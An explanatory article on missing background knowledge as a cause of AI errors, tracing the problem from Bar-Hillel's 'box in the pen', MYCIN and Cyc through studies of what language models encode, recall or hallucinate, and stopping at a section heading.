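# Missing background knowledge as a source of AI unreliability

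## What is background knowledge, and how did machines first fail without it?

Background knowledge is knowledge that a task requires but leaves unstated. People supply it without noticing, so they rarely spell it out when they give an instruction, write a text or design a program. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that lacks some of it can carry out every stated step correctly and still produce a wrong result, often one that looks right. Researchers ran into this problem in the early years of machine translation. Since then, they have mostly tried either to write the knowledge out by hand or to have the machine extract it from large amounts of text.

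Suppose someone in Berlin asks a friend to buy the food for Sunday's dinner with Anna. The friend needs three kinds of background knowledge. The first is common sense, which nearly everyone picks up by living in the world, such as that food has to be in the house before anyone can cook it. The second is facts about the world, which a person must have learned somewhere, such as that German supermarkets close on Sundays, so the friend should shop on Saturday. The third is facts about the situation at hand, such as that Anna is allergic to nuts. A newcomer to the city would have the common sense and could look up the opening hours, but would probably learn about the allergy only by asking.

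"Knowledge" is a loose word for all this. Strictly, a person can know only what is true. A belief is a state of taking something to be true, and it may be mistaken: if the friend thinks the shop stays open until ten on Saturday and it shuts at eight, the friend believed it and did not know it. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether evidence, argument or a reliable source. A sign on the shop door would justify the belief about ten o'clock even if the sign were out of date, while a lucky guess could be true with no justification at all. Philosophers still dispute what turns a true belief into knowledge, and logicians have built separate formal systems for knowing and believing. AI engineers are more relaxed, and apply the word to whatever information a system holds and uses, including rules with exceptions. (A few supermarkets in German railway stations do open on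 Sundays.)

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) illustrates the problem with a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story says, "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, since most languages have different words for the two. Grammar doesn't settle this, because both are nouns and fit the same place in the sentence, and a dictionary only lists both meanings. Yet any reader of English picks the playpen at once because, Bar-Hillel explained, readers know roughly how big writing pens, toy boxes and playpens are.

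The standard answer at the time was to look at more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had argued that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word will settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that this holds for intelligent readers, for whom the author wrote the text. But a machine could process the whole paragraph about John, or a whole book, and find nothing about the size of toy boxes. Neighbouring words can also mislead. A program that links "inkstand" with writing pens will translate "pen" into French correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" but incorrectly in "The inkstand was in the pen".

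When he showed colleagues the example, they usually asked why he couldn't simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought "utterly chimerical" because people know far more than they could have stored. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had made a serious proposal for getting a machine to draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

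Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future, and that a human editor would have to go over the output. He did not oppose all machine translation, and *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the longer survey to which his argument is an appendix, has a section that treats partly mechanized translation as attainable soon. He admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, but guessed that they are rare in some scientific texts. Errors can be harder to catch when such cases are rare. If a Russian word in chemistry papers nearly always has one English equivalent, a specialist glossary will supply that equivalent in the exceptional case too, and the editor will get a sentence that makes sense but is wrong, with nothing to indicate the error.

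Bar-Hillel's argument shows that the knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the text, the grammar and the dictionary. He also wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" would choose the right meaning of "pen", but he based this on the lack of any proposal in 1960 for giving a machine that knowledge. The argument therefore doesn't show that a machine could never have it.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

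In the 1970s researchers tried to get around this difficulty by building expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge of a field so narrow that common sense hardly seemed to matter. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. They entered symptoms, suspected organisms and laboratory results, and the program matched these against a set of rules and recommended antibiotics. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

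McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what programs like MYCIN had information about. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients, McCarthy wrote, were "not really part of the ontology", the set of things the program could represent. MYCIN asked many questions about the patient being treated, but no variable in its rules stood for a patient, and it never compared one patient's infection with another's.

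McCarthy's example is a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. Given that fact, MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills through loss of fluid, and the program had no rule about that. MYCIN could specify how long a treatment should last, but McCarthy complained, in the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, that it made no prognosis. It mapped findings to treatments without representing what would happen to the patient, so a physician could not ask it what penicillin would do in this case, or when the patient might go home. McCarthy added that no formalism he knew of could conveniently express two processes running at once, such as an antibiotic killing bacteria while the damaged intestine loses fluid.

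MYCIN handled unfamiliar organisms differently. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after the program was finished, and for any new bacterium MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response", so a physician could tell that something was missing. In the cholera case, a matching rule produced a prescription, and nothing on the screen showed that anything was missing. McCarthy thought a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea too. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had some and understood the program's limits. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether it was safe to assume this of doctors in general, and the program never went into routine use.

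### Writing the background down

McCarthy had met a purer form of the trouble with change in 1969, when he and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in mathematical logic. What they called the frame problem is how a reasoner can know what an action leaves unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a red object is in a house. Under one rule, painting an object gives it the new colour, and under another, moving it gives it the new position. Somebody paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The two rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer can add a statement that moving leaves colour unchanged, and another that painting leaves position unchanged. With M actions and N properties, however, that takes nearly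 M × N statements, or close to 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. A more compact solution is to assume by default that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because it never lets a new fact cancel an old conclusion. Logicians therefore developed systems that do, and *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

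Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how a machine can tell which facts are relevant, which has proved harder to answer. Suppose a robot lifts a cup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon in it, but the teapot and the room temperature have not changed. Checking every stored fact after every movement would take far too long, so the robot should check only the relevant ones. Which ones are relevant depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled; if it is cleaning the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf matters more. A designer can write rules for recognizing each kind of job, but those rules also have to pick out the relevant features.

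This regress was part of Hubert Dreyfus's case against the enterprise. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argued that programmers could not write the background down because most of it is know-how, a set of skills for dealing with things and people, rather than facts. He borrowed an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society where gifts matter, giving back an identical object straight away amounts to refusing the gift, and the right return gift depends on timing and occasion. Members of the society get this right without consulting any rule. Dreyfus granted that people may well begin with rules when they learn a skill, but he compared inferring that they still follow those rules unconsciously to supposing that a cyclist who once had training wheels still rides on invisible ones.

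The 1998 lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* uses a children's story to show what happens when a programmer tries to write background knowledge as rules. Penny and Janet are shopping for Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a kite, but Penny objects that Jack has a kite and will make her take "it" back. A four-year-old understands that "it" is the new kite, even though the kite mentioned last is the one Jack already owns. To get the same answer from a machine, the programmer adds a rule that people do not want two of the same thing. But the rule is false for marbles, cookies and dollar bills, and those exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles.

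Dreyfus also argued that the more facts a program stores, the longer it takes to find the relevant ones, whereas a person who knows more about a situation finds the relevant facts more easily. He took this as a sign that people do not store what they know as a list of sentences. He saw no good reason to expect the project to succeed, though he did not claim to have proved it impossible.

Dreyfus's chief opponent was Douglas Lenat, who thought that earlier researchers had not tried hard enough. In 1984 Lenat set out to build what Bar-Hillel had dismissed, or something very close to it. His project, Cyc, was to hold the knowledge that the writer of an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have, in a form from which a computer could draw inferences. Lenat answered Dreyfus's point about skills and feelings by saying that Cyc did not need to have them, only descriptions of them detailed enough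 to reason about people who have them.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff collected background knowledge. They took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. The staff extracted the assertions that horses have heads, that barns have roofs and that barns do not have heads. They then generalized each assertion as far as they could while keeping it true by default (animals have heads), wrote it in a logical language and checked it by hand. Some generalizations saved a great deal of work. Distinguishing 10,000 common kinds of living thing one pair at a time would take on the order of a hundred million statements, such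 as that a moose is not a mouse. Instead, the team connected Cyc to the Linnaean classification of species and added a single rule that two groups are distinct unless one falls under the other.

In one worked example, Cyc infers that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when they learn of such an accomplishment by someone they love, that seeing an event tells you who did what, and that happy people smile. To show that the person is smiling, the program assumes that they are not and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. The chain of steps then serves as the answer to "why?". Since each rule holds only by default, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof, and longer chains are weaker. If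 an argument rested on a hundred independent rules that each held 99 percent of the time, all hundred would hold in only about 37 percent of cases.

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the project had by then taken 100 person-years of labour and held about a million hand-made axioms. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and held tens of millions of assertions. Cyc could immediately infer how many thumbs Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, a fact nobody had entered, and could show each step and the origin of each rule. Bar-Hillel had found this kind of inference missing in machines, though Cyc could make it only for questions that somebody had put into its language. Cyc was also used commercially. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organizational chart showed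 that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

Dreyfus and Lenat were each partly right about scale. Cyc contained a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any question, but it was so slow that more than a million consecutive queries to it ran out of time. Lenat eventually had it switched off, and nothing useful was lost. So Dreyfus was right that general search through a vast stock of facts would be too slow. Cyc stayed fast by using over 1,100 specialized reasoners, each with a shortcut for one type of problem. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked human experts what shortcuts they used and programmed those into Cyc. Lenat had said in advance that he would deal with the problem this way, and it worked for answering questions, though it required even more manual labour.

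Cyc was ultimately meant to learn by reading on its own. *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project, puts the cost at 200 million dollars and finds no evidence that it produced general intelligence. Other researchers made little use of the system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests that this may be partly because it was closed to outsiders.

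### Learning it from text

In 1992, Dreyfus pointed to neural networks as an alternative to giving machines rules. A neural network learns from examples and stores information in the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Today's language models are very large neural networks, and nobody enters their background knowledge by hand.

During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. For example, if the text is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too small", and the model has processed the text up to "too", it assigns "small" some probability p. Its error on that word is −ln p, which is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, in the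 direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. A model can learn that a container must be larger than its contents even if no sentence says so, because that regularity shapes what people write about suitcases, boxes and garages, and a model that has captured it predicts all those sentences better. Information stored in a model's weights in this way is called parametric knowledge.

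A model at this stage continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of questions with good answers and on answers that people or other programs have graded. This training adjusts the same weights. No one ever lists what the model has learned, whereas every assertion in Cyc has an entry that an engineer can find and correct.

The trophy and suitcase example comes from a test that its designers meant to be unsolvable by statistics alone. Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) presents it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference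 changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy; with "small", it is the suitcase. The machine is given one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, so always picking the nearer noun works half the time. The rules also excluded pairs that word association could settle, such as one in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

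*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In May 2019 a language model with additional training on sentences of this kind reached 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273, and by November another had reached 90.1 percent. The trophy sentence requires the same knowledge as Bar-Hillel's box, namely which things are big enough to hold which others. Statistical learning from text had supplied that knowledge without a body or a hand-written encyclopedia. This weakens Dreyfus's suggestion that a person may need bodily skills to acquire common sense even from books, at least for machines and questions of this type.

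Kocijan and his co-authors, two of whom had helped design the test, did not conclude that machines now had common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in 2011 that clever engineers would find a way to solve this narrow kind of problem without advancing machine understanding, and Kocijan's group conceded that he had been right. Another early critic, Charles Ortiz, had wanted each system to explain its choice of noun. The best system of 2019 made about 246 correct choices and 27 wrong ones, but without explanations, its score doesn't show what knowledge it lacked in the 27.

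## Which knowledge do today's models lack, and which can they only not recall?

When a language model gets a fact wrong, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled when the question is asked. The wrong answer looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. A missing fact requires more training text, a larger model or a document supplied with the question. If the fact is stored, asking differently or letting the model generate intermediate text before it answers may be enough.

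In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the facts a model lacks from those it has stored but can't recall, using 13 models from Google and OpenAI. They call storing a fact "encoding" and retrieving it "recall". The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts in the test but often failed to recall them.

### Ten questions about one fact

The test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts, each of which connects two things named in a Wikipedia article. One article says that three former members of Friends Again founded the band Love and Money in Glasgow in 1985 with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To find out whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. A second prompt gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name, because models trained to answer questions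 don't always finish a sentence as expected. Both prompts resemble text that the model probably processed in training.

Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in more conversational wording. The other two work in reverse, asking which band Paterson founded with three people from Friends Again. The researchers also asked these four questions as multiple choice. Every model answered all ten questions eight times with "thinking" (generating intermediate steps before the final answer) and eight times without. Another model graded the responses, which numbered about 4.5 million.

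A model's grade on a question q is g(q) = c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct responses and i is the number of incorrect ones. The model passes the question if g(q) is above 0.5. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two prompts that contain the passage. It knows the fact if it passes all four open questions, in both wordings and both directions. Thinking doesn't count towards encoding, since a model might work out a fact that it never stored. "Knows" here describes only the model's behaviour, not belief or justification.

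These definitions sort facts into five profiles. One example is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. In an encoding failure, the model can neither complete the article's sentence nor answer the questions. In a recall failure, it completes the sentence but fails at least one question even with thinking. For instance, it may name the club when asked where Oasis first played, but not the band when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. In direct recall, it answers all four questions correctly without thinking. In recall with thinking, it does so only after generating some intermediate text, perhaps about the band's early days. In inference without encoding, it cannot complete the sentence but guesses the club because Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk put on new bands there. That guess is right, but a similar guess about another band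 could easily be wrong.

The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models tested, and for the largest and smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 27 billion and 1 billion weights.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
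| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent, but without thinking they failed to recall 26 and 34 percent, respectively. The Gemma models suggest how these recall failures arise. The largest had far fewer encoding failures than the smallest but more than twice as many recall failures, because it still could not recall many of the facts it had stored. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since, but newer models do not always store more. GPT-5.2 encoded 92 percent, slightly less than GPT-5.

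The definitions account for part of the gap, because a model needs one success out of two to count as having encoded a fact but four out of four to count as knowing it. A stricter comparison still leaves a gap. GPT-5 passed both questions that run in the same direction as the article for only 83 percent of the facts it had encoded. The passages may also contain hints, although the researchers had a model discard any fact that a reader could guess from the passage.

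Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but not recalled directly, at least in models trained to think before answering. This is odd because the Oasis question doesn't require several steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues favour the explanation that thinking produces text that helps the model recall the stored fact, much as a person retraces an evening to remember a name. Their evidence is that thinking recovered less than 20 percent of the facts that a model had not encoded. They grant that the model might instead derive the fact from other facts, since a model that lacks one fact about Oasis may also lack the related facts it would need. The models' answers also became more consistently right across the eight tries, which counts against a third explanation, that thinking only makes answers more varied so that the right one turns up now and then.

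The benefit seems to depend on training. When the researchers merely prompted the Gemma models to reason step by step, the models reached a right answer more often but gave it less consistently.

### Facts asked backwards

Models can sometimes recall a fact in one direction but not in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts about fictitious people and trained GPT-3 on thirty wordings of each. Some facts put the description before the name, for example that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. For these, the model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when asked questions such as who composed the piece, but gave the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when asked who the person was. When the name had come first in training, the correct name was no more probable after the description than a random one. Larger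 models, more wordings and extra examples in both orders made no difference.

They found the same pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it could name the child in only 33 percent. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private people. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

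The training method explains much of this. A model learns to predict what comes next, so a sentence that begins with "Abyssal Melodies" and ends with "Uriah Hawthorne" trains it to produce the name after the title, but not the title after the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text, scored about 80 percent on a test of reversed facts where Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more ordinary text does not solve the problem, because most facts are rare however much text there is. They trained a model on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and it did far better on reversed questions.

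In 2023, this looked like knowledge the model had never acquired. Berglund and colleagues called it a failure to make basic logical deductions from the training text, though they noted that a model can make the reversal if the original sentence is in the prompt.

WikiProfile found a much milder version, probably because real facts often appear in both orders. GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its encoded facts when asked in the article's direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. But on multiple-choice questions, nine of the 13 models did better in the reverse direction, and the other four did about equally well in both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

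This goes further than their evidence. A multiple-choice question about Paterson's band lists "Love and Money" among the options, so the model could start from that name and check whether it leads to Paterson, the direction it learned. Thinking, which cut GPT-5's gap from nine points to two, could help in the same way if the model generates candidate bands and checks each one. The weights contain the information, and users can get it out, but the experiment doesn't show that the model has stored a link from Paterson to the band.

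### Rarely mentioned facts

Models also do worse on facts that few texts mention. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this by counting, for each trivia question, the training documents that name both its subject and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were ten thousand. The count was rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

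Rare facts might have been harder for some other reason, so Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had made the model more accurate. The researchers also extended the trend across model sizes and estimated that good performance on rare facts might take a quadrillion weights, over five thousand times as many as BLOOM had.

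Counting documents requires access to the training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) instead used a subject's popularity as a stand-in for how often the web discusses it. WikiProfile similarly uses Wikipedia page views. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Thinking helped more with the rare facts, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

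The two studies are compatible. Kandpal and colleagues counted right answers, which require both encoding and recall, so their method could not show which one had failed when an answer was wrong. The older explanation still fits small models well, since they fail to store many rare facts. For the largest models, the estimate of a quadrillion weights now looks too high, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia.

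That last condition matters because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that there would be something to measure even in a small model. Developers are likely to prioritize Wikipedia in training, and other websites copy and paraphrase it, so even its least visited pages are better documented than most of what people know. The dimensions of a discontinued spare part or the rules of a village water cooperative may appear on a single web page, or on none. Encoding failures may still be common for facts like these, and the 95 to 98 percent figure is not evidence against that. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists specialist, cultural and time-dependent knowledge alongside rare facts as areas where models keep failing.

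### Too recent, or never written down

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The boundary is blurred because people keep writing about an event for years. Data collected in January will include many texts about the previous spring but few about December, so a model can also be unreliable about the last months before its official cutoff.

One answer that Calderon and colleagues reproduce may be an example. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which institution received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024. The correct answer was the American Museum of Natural History, but the model replied that the loan took place in December 2022 and that it therefore could not answer. We can't tell the cause from one response. A user who didn't know the date might well have accepted the wrong one.

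Facts that change after a model's training cutoff cause a different kind of error. If a country has elected a new prime minister since then, a model may recall the old one instantly, however the question is worded and in both directions. It would pass WikiProfile's test for knowing a fact, but its answer would be out of date. Thinking longer would not help, because the newer fact isn't in the weights. The researchers used only facts that stay the same over time, so their results don't measure how often models give outdated answers.

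Some knowledge never gets into the training data. Much of it is in private files, such as a hospital's records or a company's notes on why it dropped a product. Other knowledge exists only in people's heads. The previous owner of a house knows which tap sticks, and a nurse may know that a certain patient always says she is fine when she isn't. Most facts about the person asking the question, like Anna's nut allergy, are also missing from the data. A particular fact that nobody recorded usually leaves no trace in what other people write, unlike the unstated rule that a container must be larger than its contents.

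A model can have some of the knowledge behind a skill and lack the rest. It can store a great deal of what bakers have written about kneading dough, but bakers also go by how the dough feels, and they may never have put most of that into words. The model can therefore give fluent, largely correct advice and still lack the knowledge an experienced baker would use to judge a particular bowl of dough.

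### Questions that are easy for people

The errors discussed so far concern facts that many people wouldn't know either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special training. The questions come in families of four related questions. The first question in each family had to be simple and familiar, and a wrong answer to it had to look absurd coming from a leading model. At least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Because of this selection, the test shows where models are weak but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

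On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a family of question variants counted only if the model answered all of them correctly and consistently across repeated tries. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with just over 92 percent. Some drop is inevitable when every try has to succeed. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The lower score is closer to what matters to someone who runs the same task every day, but it does not reveal new gaps in knowledge.

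Most of the errors were probably not due to missing knowledge, since visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model that miscounts the mugs may have plenty of information about mugs and steam, but more facts about the world would not correct its misreading of the picture. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the model missed a detail in the image, because reasoning that helps it recall a stored fact cannot supply that detail.

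Inconsistent answers are harder to classify. With repeated tries, the five best models gave a right answer at least once in every family, so they did not lack the ability altogether. But when the answer is a small number, one success in several tries may be luck. To guard against this, WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded only if a majority of responses are correct.

*Humanity's First Exam* provides little evidence about common sense, because only 16 of its 544 questions fall under common sense and physical reasoning, and many of the others test whether a model can follow formatting rules or manipulate symbols. The best evidence comes from tests based on, or similar to, a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Somebody wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether they should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning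 Quality* (2026), the person who first posted the question tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. Online commenters connected this with the frame problem, since the difficulty is in picking out the relevant unstated fact, that the car has to be at the car wash.

The models are unlikely to lack that fact. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable "walk" was than "drive" in seven models with downloadable weights, as the distance to the car wash rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is the right answer at every distance. In six of the models, "walk" was more probable at short distances, and "drive" overtook it only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The curve had nearly the same shape as the one for a trip to a coffee shop, but it favoured walking less at every distance. So the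 purpose of the trip pushed the answer towards driving, but not strongly enough to outweigh the short distance.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests with a similar trap, such as asking for a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to produce a plan in 54.8 percent of cases. The researchers had selected requests that made models fail, and stronger models have appeared since the results came out in July.

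When Wu and colleagues asked about the same situation without the misleading task, the models could often supply the relevant common sense. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but the wording of the request suppresses it. However, they ran this check on cases in which the model had noticed the problem and carried on anyway, which made up 13.5 percent of Opus 4.7's responses. In another 31.1 percent, Opus 4.7 completed the task without mentioning any problem. In those cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had the knowledge and not applied it.

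A right answer can be just as ambiguous. A model that always recommended driving would answer the car wash question correctly, but it would also wrongly recommend driving the 50 metres to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a few words at most, such as "couch" in one and "lamp" in the other, so that a hidden requirement applies to only one question in each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct, more laborious option every time the requirement applied. It also chose that option in 18 percent of trials where the requirement did not apply, compared with 10 percent for human raters.

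## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

A model that lacks a fact often hallucinates instead of saying so, which means it presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

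The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which attributes hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. Learning to predict text makes some false statements unavoidable at first, and the tests that developers later use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his three co-authors first made this argument in September 2025. The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, adds an experiment with four leading models.

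### Producing statements and judging them

A base model is one that has only learned to predict text. Its training text contains false statements, so it is bound to repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues show that it would still make errors if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares producing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Any model that generates text can also be used to classify text as valid or invalid, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. A text is classified as valid if its probability is above some threshold, and as invalid otherwise. If this method misclassifies many texts, the model must also generate many false statements.

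To make this exact, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. The threshold is 1/|E|. Half of the statements in the judging test come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are false statements picked at random from E. Call the judge's error rate on this test err_judge, and call the probability that the model produces a false statement err. Then

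err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ (delta) compares the texts above the threshold in two ways. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and the share of the training source that they make up.

The factor of two appears in both kinds of mistake a judge can make. The first is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice as much. The second is rejecting a valid statement. Suppose 20 percent of the training source falls below the threshold. The judge rejects all of it and so gets 10 percent of the test wrong, because valid statements make up half of the test. If δ is zero, the model also produces texts from below the threshold 20 percent of the time. Nearly all of these must be false, because there are only |V| valid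 statements and the model produces each one below the threshold with a probability of at most 1/|E|.

The inequality also holds for questions and answers, with V and E counted separately for each question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5 percent. A model might have learned the right date for 80 percent of the people in the test and give all 365 dates the same probability for the other 20 percent. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the judge rejects the right date for those people and gets 10 percent of the test wrong. By the inequality, the model's error rate must then be at least 19.5 percent. The actual rate is 19.9 percent, because a random guess is right once in 365 tries.

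This lower limit is informative only when there are far more plausible false statements than valid ones, which is true of birthdays but not of yes-or-no questions, and when δ is small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. Calibration usually means that it rains on 80 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain, but here the model's probabilities only have to match the training source at a single threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would meet this requirement without having learned anything.

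Training on next-word prediction tends to make δ small. If a model gives too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor will reduce its prediction error, and training adjusts the model to reduce that error. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the error starts to change as this factor is adjusted, so δ is zero when no small adjustment reduces the error.

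In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, raised the obvious objection that a model could avoid all false statements by answering "I don't know" every time. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, explains why this doesn't contradict the theorem's inequality. Such a model puts all its probability on one response that is much less common in the training text than in the model's output. Its δ is therefore close to 1, which cancels out the judge's errors and leaves a lower limit of about zero.

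### Facts with no pattern

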